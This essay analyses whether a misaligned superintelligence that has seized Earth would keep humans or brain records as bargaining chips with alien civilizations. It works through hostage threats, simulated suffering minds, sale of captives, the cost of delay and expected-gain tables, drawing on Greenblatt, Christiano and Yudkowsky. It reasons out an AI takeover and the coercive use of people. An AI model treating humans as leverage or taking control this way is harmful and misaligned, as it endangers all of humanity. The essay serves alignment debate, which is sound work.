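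A misaligned AI has another difficulty, because it took the planet from the people it is displaying. If the captives can speak freely, they will tell visitors what happened. A neighbour might reasonably conclude that the AI spares the weak when doing so takes little effort and pushes them aside when they have something it wants.

Humans might also matter too little to affect the bargaining. Australia has opposed Japanese whaling and objected to the mistreatment of exported livestock in Indonesian slaughterhouses, but these disputes are a small part of its relations with either country. Aliens could similarly disapprove of how the AI treated humans and still trade with it.

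### Asking aliens to reward good treatment

Before any takeover, humans could try to strengthen the AI's incentive to treat them well. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (James_Miller and avturchin, 2025) proposes broadcasting a message to other civilizations. In it, humans would warn that Earth may soon produce a misaligned superintelligence, and advise the recipients not to run code or build anything sent from Earth until they have checked who is in control here. Humans would also ask them to treat an AI more favourably if it has treated its creators well, and promise to do the same for any AI the other civilizations create. The message would probably be in future AIs' training data, so a misaligned AI would know about the request.

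The senders could use existing transmitters, such as the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. One suggested target is the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. An AI on Earth would have to wait 5 million years for a reply before it could conclude that nobody there had heard. If the AI set out for Andromeda next year at 90% of light speed, the warning would arrive about 280,000 years before the AI did.

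Some commenters on *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* objected that aliens at our level would benefit only if the message reached them in the couple of centuries between inventing radio and either destroying themselves or becoming wiser. One reply was that broadcasting is so cheap that even a tiny chance of success could justify it. Another was that the request to reward good treatment could still work on much older civilizations.

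The signal's weakness is a more serious problem. When a commenter asked how large a receiver in Andromeda would have to be to detect it, nobody produced a calculation. The main reply was that advanced civilizations would have bigger receivers, perhaps the size of structures they might build around stars. An earlier, similar proposal, *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), concedes that radio signals from Earth stay legible for a few hundred light years at most. The civilizations an expanding AI is likely to meet are much farther away than Andromeda. In the half-speed example, a signal sent today would reach the neighbour's frontier 2 billion light years from Earth. That is 800 times as far as Andromeda, so the signal would be at least 640,000 times weaker than at Andromeda.

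Aliens would also have to understand the message. The senders could write it in CosmicOS, an artificial language meant for any civilization that knows physics and computing, but nobody in the discussion knew of a test in which people deciphered it without help. Other commenters feared a broadcast would invite an attack. But James_Miller and avturchin think anyone able to harm Earth almost certainly knows about it already, because its atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years.

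Even aliens who received and understood the message might have no reason to do as it asked. If the AI has taken over, humans can't keep their side of the promise. Civilizations that already care how an AI treated its makers don't need the request. The request could sway only those that honour bargains with people who would have kept their word if things had gone better. The AI might still hesitate to kill everyone, since it only has to think aliens may have heard the message. But it would be better than humans at working out how far the signal carries.

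*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes that humans commit to punishing any AI that isn't aligned with its makers, and any civilization that has heard of this commitment but hasn't made it too. The author hopes that a misaligned AI would fear enough such enemies to change its goals slightly in its makers' favour.

The proposal assumes that each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to its resources, which grow roughly with the cube of the time it has been expanding. An AI that had been expanding for twice as long as its enemy would then win eight times out of nine, so an old AI would have little to fear from young civilizations. The punishment is also a threat, and an AI with a policy of not giving in to threats might ignore it. That policy would give the AI no reason to ignore an offer of better treatment.

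### Could the AI use something other than humans?

An AI may not need captives to make threats. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* says that acting against an AI can mean war or creating huge amounts of whatever it hates, and gives the joking example of filling the universe with "anti-paperclips" to oppose a paperclip maximizer. An AI that met a civilization opposed to suffering could build new minds that suffer, perhaps more than a human would for the same energy. It could make them at the boundary when it needed them, so it would have nothing to store for billions of years and the other side would have nobody to rescue beforehand. The extra gain from having real humans, $G$ in the inequality, would then be close to zero.

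Humans may still have one advantage over newly made minds as leverage. A civilization that gives in to threats to make new minds suffer could face the same demand from every neighbour with a supply of energy, so it has a very strong reason to refuse. But only someone who holds particular people, or their records, can threaten those people. A civilization that cares about them might be more willing to give in, because doing so wouldn't encourage threats from neighbours who have no captives.

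The original humans are worth more than imitations to a buyer who wants to rescue people who have already lived, or who wants to know how Earth's civilization really developed. In the same way, parents whose child has been kidnapped would not accept a stranger made to look like her.

Such a buyer would worry about forgeries, but it could check whether the memories in billions of records agreed, which would make it hard for the AI to invent people one at a time. The AI could produce consistent memories by simulating an entire false history. But if the simulated people were conscious, they would have lived through that history, and a buyer who cares about existing people might want to rescue them too.

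An AI selling humans would rarely need to keep them alive, since an advanced buyer could revive them from records. Living captives would be worth more to a buyer who thinks scanning kills a person, or who wants a culture that has never been interrupted. Such a buyer would probably care how the captives had lived, so the AI would have to keep them in decent conditions.

The buyer's reasons would also affect how many people it was worth recording. A rescuer would want everyone, but a few thousand records might be enough for a historian or a collector.

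If the AI wants to show that it spared its makers, no other minds can substitute for humans. Records alone might be some evidence of restraint, because they would show that the AI hadn't destroyed its makers beyond recovery, but living people would be much better evidence.

### Humans as evidence about aliens

The AI might also want to study humans to find out what kind of aliens it could meet. *Message to Any Future AI*, a text that sets out reasons for an AI not to exterminate humanity, mentions that humans could be useful in simulations of the past, which the AI might need to work out why nobody has seen any aliens. In an old forum exchange, a commenter argued that many superintelligences, even one that wanted only gold atoms, would study their own origins intensely for this purpose. The commenter thought humans could remain useful evidence for billions of years.

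Others doubted that the AI would need living humans for long. One generation might provide more than enough data, and the AI could also study animals, other AIs, or life forms it designed for experiments. One participant agreed that an AI might study humans to predict hostile aliens, but pointed out that this wouldn't protect the humans' quality of life. An accurate simulation of human history would include its famines and wars, and many of the people in it would die young.

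The AI could cause the same kind of harm without any humans. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says that an AI that models an alien civilization in enough detail might create conscious beings inside the model and mistreat them. The entry suggests designing the first advanced AI not to think about aliens, because no known task would require a limited AI to do so. It warns that this would be difficult because a capable AI would naturally consider why there are no visible signs of aliens.

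### What would happen to the captives?

Threats could cause vast numbers of minds to suffer. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that using humans as a threat would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. He adds that someone else might make the threat and pay the AI to carry it out. The victims could far outnumber the people alive at the takeover, because the AI could simulate copies of them. If one star's energy output is enough to simulate everyone now alive, a hundredth of a galaxy's stars could power about a billion copies of each person. Killing all humans at the takeover wouldn't necessarily prevent suffering on this scale, because the AI could make new minds to threaten any civilization that objects to suffering in general.

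An AI that hopes to sell its captives would mostly keep them in storage, where they feel nothing. If no buyer appears, the result for them is the same as if they had died when the AI scanned them. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks there is about a 50% chance that the AI wouldn't store any human brain states in the long term. If it did store them for trade, he gives less than a 1% chance that it would meet interested aliens and that the deal would lead to a flourishing human civilization. A sale could be profitable for the AI without going well for the humans, since the buyers might keep a few of them in a zoo or never run the stored brain states.

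Good treatment is the use most likely to give people tolerable lives from the start. They would need to be healthy and reasonably content, but the AI wouldn't have to give them any power. It might restrict their technology and keep them from contacting its alien neighbours, so that they couldn't side with a rival. If it expected visitors to check only that humans had survived, it might provide only subsistence. Someone who thinks preventing suffering matters most might consider billions of years of such lives worse than a quick extinction.

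If the AI doesn't know what its neighbours will want, it might store records of everyone and also keep a small living population. Even if it treated these people well, it might threaten to harm them if it met a civilization that cared about them but wouldn't buy them or reward it for treating them well. News of the threats would spread slowly, so the damage to its reputation might not deter it much. The captives would be safer if the AI had bound itself at the start never to harm them.

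## Would keeping humans repay the cost?

An AI that keeps humans for later bargaining devotes resources to them soon after the takeover and may get nothing back for hundreds of millions of years, if ever. Those resources and any return are both tiny shares of what the AI will eventually own, so whether keeping humans is worthwhile depends on which is larger.

### What the AI gives up

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated that keeping humans would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth, and that keeping people alive in shelters while industry wrecks the planet would take even less. He said that scanning everyone and keeping only the records might take about a trillionth.

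Food, space and energy account for almost none of the cost of keeping humans. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Even if growing their food took a thousand times as much, that would be only about two parts in a trillion. Greenblatt thinks that giving humans a whole star a few decades after the takeover would use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the AI's eventual resources.

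The AI would lose much more through delay. An AI building as fast as it can would fill Earth with industry, and Christiano expects the damage to the climate to kill people well before any shell of solar collectors blocks the Sun. To prevent this, the AI would have to pause while it moves people somewhere safe, or do more of its early building in space, which is slower. Either choice would delay every later step, including the launch of every probe, while the most distant galaxies pass out of reach. Ord calculates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, or roughly three galaxies, and that the proportion is much the same for probes travelling at any speed above 2% of light speed.

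Christiano guesses that sparing people would delay the AI by a month rather than a year. He thinks the delay would be hours or days if AI improves as abruptly as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects. Greenblatt guesses that sheltering people would delay the AI by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be less than a year. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make the shelters, stop while people moved in, and then continue.

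| What the AI keeps | Delay | Share of resources lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | Under 3 years | Under 6 in 10 billion | Under 10 |
| People in shelters | About a month | 1.7 in 100 billion | A quarter of one |
| Brain records only | About 2 days | 1 in a trillion | A fiftieth of one |

The two days in the last row are the delay that would lose a trillionth. Greenblatt later said that scanning people might take about as long as sheltering them, because the AI would have to round them up in both cases. Keeping only records would then save little time unless the AI scanned only a few thousand people.

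The losses in the table assume that nobody else is competing for the galaxies. With neighbours, a delay would lose the AI somewhat more. In the earlier half-speed example, where two civilizations start 3 billion light years apart, a year's delay moves the boundary a quarter of a light year closer to Earth. An AI with such neighbours on all sides would lose about one part in 2 billion of its territory, two or three times Ord's figure.

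Carrying the records could also slow the AI down. Nobody knows how large a brain record would be, but at a petabyte (a million gigabytes) each, eight billion of them would take up 8 million exabytes, far more than the library of technology Shulman imagined on each probe. The AI could keep the leading probes light by sending the records on a second wave of craft.

### Why a low price isn't enough

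In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues against people who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a hole for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. Yudkowsky stresses that he is claiming only that a mind won't give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it doesn't have.

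He also doesn't think people could get sunlight by trading with the AI. Arnault might pay $77 for a biscuit he especially likes, but not if a shop sells the same biscuit for less. Likewise, the AI would have no reason to trade with people if it could make better use of the sunlight itself.

A reader pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so it would be correct to guess that he would spare something for the less fortunate. Others replied that he chose the causes, and that a stranger still shouldn't expect $77 from him. One imagined a later AI refusing to preserve Earth because every earlier generation of AI would then want a planet too.

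An AI would lose much less by sparing the sunlight Yudkowsky discusses than by delaying. If it lived off the Sun for ten years before launching its first probes, it would lose about a seventh of a second by leaving a gap in its solar collectors for Earth's sunlight. But his argument doesn't require a large loss, and it applies just as well to losing a month.

The commenter on Greenblatt's notes who compared humans to apples also pointed out that a billionth of everything could still be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. Another commenter assumed a computing density that they considered a plausible minimum for what an AI could achieve. At that density, the matter needed to keep one person comfortable could do as much computing in a second as all today's computers could do in about 3 billion years, but the matter needed for eight billion people is only about a hundred-billionth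 of Earth's mass. Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the share lost is what matters when considering whether humanity should hurry into space.

The galaxy objection is much stronger against keeping humans out of slight kindness than against keeping them as an investment, where the AI would give up galaxies to gain galaxies. An AI that values every star has good reason to give up one galaxy if it expects to gain two.

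A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares humans to an inherited art object that takes up a dollar's worth of space each year. An owner who doesn't like the object may still keep it because someone might one day pay far more for it. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out an AI keeping humans for this reason. Another commenter quotes him as saying he sometimes mentions the possibility of "being stored and sold to aliens a billion years later".

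### The expected gain

The AI's expected gain, $E$, is the left side of the inequality introduced at the start. It is the gain from a deal multiplied by the chances that the AI meets another civilization, that this civilization cares about humans, and that it gives the AI something in return. The gain from a deal is measured here as a share of what the AI already has.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a meeting, which lies between the answers that the two anthropic rules give. Suppose also that 5% of counterparties care about the captives, that 1% of those give in to a threat, and that the AI then gains 0.1% of what it already has. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. They give

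$$E = 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 = 2.5 \times 10^{-7},$$

or 2.5 parts in ten million. That is 250 times as much as a billionth, the top of Christiano's range, and 250,000 times as much as a trillionth.

The next table shows how far each input could fall, with the other three unchanged, before the gain only just covered the cost.

| Input | Value used | Break-even if keeping humans costs a billionth | Break-even if it costs a trillionth |
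|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a meeting | 50% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Chance that the counterparty cares | 5% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| Chance that it pays | 1% | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 25 million |
| Share of resources gained | 0.1% | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 250 million |

So the AI could be badly wrong about any one of these estimates and still come out ahead, but not about all of them. With a 10% chance of a meeting, 0.5% of counterparties caring, 0.1% of those giving in and a gain of one millionth, the expected gain is 5 parts in 10 trillion, which is too little to justify giving up even a trillionth to keep humans.

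Assuming a gain of one millionth isn't especially pessimistic. In the earlier examples, the AI demanded 10 galaxies. If it has about 13 million, as it might when its neighbours start 3 billion light years away, 10 galaxies are less than a millionth of its territory. The 0.1% gain in the first calculation would be 13,000 galaxies, which is a lot to give up in exchange for captives.

A sale would probably bring in less than a successful threat, but more civilizations would agree to buy. If half of those that care would pay the equivalent of a millionth of the AI's resources, and the other inputs are the same as in the first calculation, the expected gain is about 1.3 parts in 100 million, or twelve times the billionth.

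An AI that doesn't know which inputs are right should average the gains they produce, weighted by probability. Suppose it gives the favourable inputs for a threat only a 1% chance and the unfavourable ones 99%. The average gain is still 2.5 parts in a billion, because the gain is so much larger under the favourable inputs. This makes it hard to dismiss the investment just by doubting the numbers.

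The argument also resembles Pascal's wager, as commenters on both Greenblatt's notes and Yudkowsky's essay objected. Someone who lets small chances of large rewards decide everything has to consider all the possible rewards, and they may conflict. One alien civilization might pay extra for humans who had kept their own star system, while another might want untouched records and have no interest in descendants who had changed over millions of years. Records would probably suit more buyers than living people. A small chance of selling either doesn't justify keeping them if the same effort would bring more from something else.

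### An AI alone has more to lose

Adding up shares in this way overstates the value of captives. An AI with no neighbours ends up with far more galaxies than one with neighbours, so a billionth of its resources is a much larger amount. The AI therefore loses most by waiting when it is alone, which is also when captives can't benefit it.

An AI expanding at half the speed of light could eventually reach about 2.2 billion galaxies if it were alone in its region, or about 13 million if it had neighbours 3 billion light years away in every direction. If both cases are equally likely and the AI gives up a billionth of its galaxies to keep humans, it loses 1.1 galaxies on average. With the inputs from the first calculation, holding the captives gains it 3.2 galaxies on average. The AI still comes out ahead, but the gain is only about three times the loss, not 250 times.

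The next table gives the expected gain divided by the expected cost, both counted in galaxies. A figure below 1 is a loss.

| Chance of a meeting | Cost of a billionth | One month's delay | Cost of a trillionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain | 500 | 12,000 | 500,000 |
| 50% | 3 | 170 | 2,900 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 19 | 320 |

The dispute between the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions therefore matters a good deal for people who hope to keep the Earth. Preserving it is worthwhile if the AI is nearly sure it has neighbours, but may not be if the AI puts the chance at one in ten. The dispute hardly affects the case for keeping records, which is worthwhile in every row, at least with these inputs for what happens after a meeting.

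### What could make captives a bad investment?

These figures all assume that only real humans would get the AI the concession. If newly made minds would get it the same concession, keeping humans adds nothing. If they would get it 99% as much, keeping real humans gains a hundredth of what the table implies, and at even odds a cost of a billionth is far too high. Keeping records would still return about 29 times its cost.

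The AI could also keep records of people instead of living people. At even odds of a meeting, a month's delay is worthwhile only if having living people, rather than just their records, accounts for at least 1/170 of the expected gain. For a cost of a billionth, it has to account for about a third. Some buyers might insist on people who had never been scanned, but it is hard to believe they would make up a third of the market.

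Holding captives could also make enemies. Let $r$ be the extra chance of retaliation because the AI kept captives, and $L$ the share of its resources it would then lose, through war or because others refused to deal with it. With $C$ as the cost of keeping them, captives are worthwhile only if

$$r < \frac{E - C}{L}.$$

If keeping humans brings an expected gain of 2.5 parts in ten million and uses negligible resources, the break-even chance of retaliation is 1 in 400,000 if retaliation would take a tenth of the AI's resources, 1 in 40,000 if it would take a hundredth, and 1 in 4,000 if it would take a thousandth. Nobody could be confident that the true chance is below these levels.

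But killing everyone could make enemies too, which is one reason *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* proposes a "preserve progenitors" policy. If other civilizations would punish extermination more severely than captivity, $r$ is negative and fear of retaliation becomes a reason to keep people. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* asks aliens to favour AIs that treated their makers well, which would have the same effect if any aliens did so. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes opposing every AI that isn't aligned with its makers. That policy wouldn't affect this decision, because a misaligned AI would face the same punishment whether it had killed its makers or kept them.

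An AI that stores humans as records can also avoid retaliation by quietly erasing the records if a neighbour looks likely to punish captors. It can usually see the neighbour long before they meet, so it has time to do this. The risk of retaliation is therefore a much stronger argument against using captives for threats than against storing them.

Impatience would more surely make keeping humans a bad investment. If the value the AI places on a gain halves for every 100 million years it has to wait, a payoff a billion years away is worth about a thousandth of the same payoff today. With a 50% chance of meeting aliens, and all the resources spent at the start, keeping records would still return nearly three times what the AI put in, but keeping people in shelters would return less than it put in. This AI would be extraordinarily patient by human standards. At an ordinary discount rate of 1%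 a year, the payoff would shrink by the same factor in about 700 years.

An impatient AI also loses more by delaying. At a discount rate of 1% a year, putting everything off by a month loses nearly a thousandth of its total value. Greenblatt lists this among the main reasons a small motive to spare people might not be enough. He adds that an impatient AI is less likely to take over, because it has less interest in the far future and more reason to accept a deal with humans now. The AI in this scenario has taken over and is prepared to expand for billions of years, so extreme impatience would be a little surprising.

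Rivals on Earth are probably the greater danger. Christiano points out that if several AIs are fighting for control, a few days' lead could win one of them a much larger share of everything, even though a few days' delay hardly affects the total. If pausing to shelter people lowered an AI's chance of winning by just one in a million, the loss would be four times the expected gain of 2.5 parts in ten million. An AI in that position might do nothing to keep people alive until it had won, and by then few might be left. The rivals could all agree to pause, but only if each could check that the others had paused.

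Finally, the AI might never get around to keeping humans. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations are bad at carrying out small aims that take few resources but have little to do with the rest of their work, and he thinks an AI might be too. This seems more likely if the AI is only slightly kind than if it sees keeping humans as an investment. An AI that had worked out that a month's delay might gain it several galaxies would have a reason to plan for it.

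### How likely are people to survive?

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research give the most detailed estimate, a 25% chance of human extinction in the 300 years after an AI takeover. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points of that risk and for most of the deaths he expects. About 5 points come from the takeover itself, in which an AI might kill people to win or to stay in power, and about 4 come from the possibility that an AI actively wants to kill people or alter them beyond recognition.

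He gets the 15% by starting from his 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, because of impatience, rivals or error, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that it exists and is enough. He then raises the chance of survival because some AIs might have a much stronger motive, and others might not want to expand quickly.

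He became a little less optimistic in the comments. He raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. He also thought it only about 35% likely that the AI would care enough, for its own reasons, to use more than a ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. He put the chance that trade would provide enough incentive at about 75%, assuming the AI cares about bargains with beings it never meets and nobody offers more for some other outcome.

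When a commenter asked where his confidence came from, he attributed perhaps 60% to trade and 40% to the AI's own preferences. Trade here covers deals with aliens the AI meets, bargains without any contact, and rewards from anyone who might be simulating the AI. He doesn't say how much of the 60% comes from aliens the AI meets, but it may be little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that aliens of any kind, met or not, would give the AI a sufficient motive, which is the top of the range a commenter on the notes suggested. If that chance is independent of the AI's other reasons, removing it would lower his 85% only to about 83%, because in most cases the AI would already have another reason to spare people.

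Even those two points overstate what alien buyers would do for anyone alive at the takeover. Another commenter put the chance that trade would save people from something like death above 1% only because they doubted their own reasoning. Part of the problem is that trade gives the AI more reason to store records of people than to keep them living. Greenblatt expects the AI to run at least some stored minds if it has any motive to do so, because running them would take so few resources. An AI that keeps them only for sale has no such motive until a buyer asks, so they could stay switched off for a billion years.
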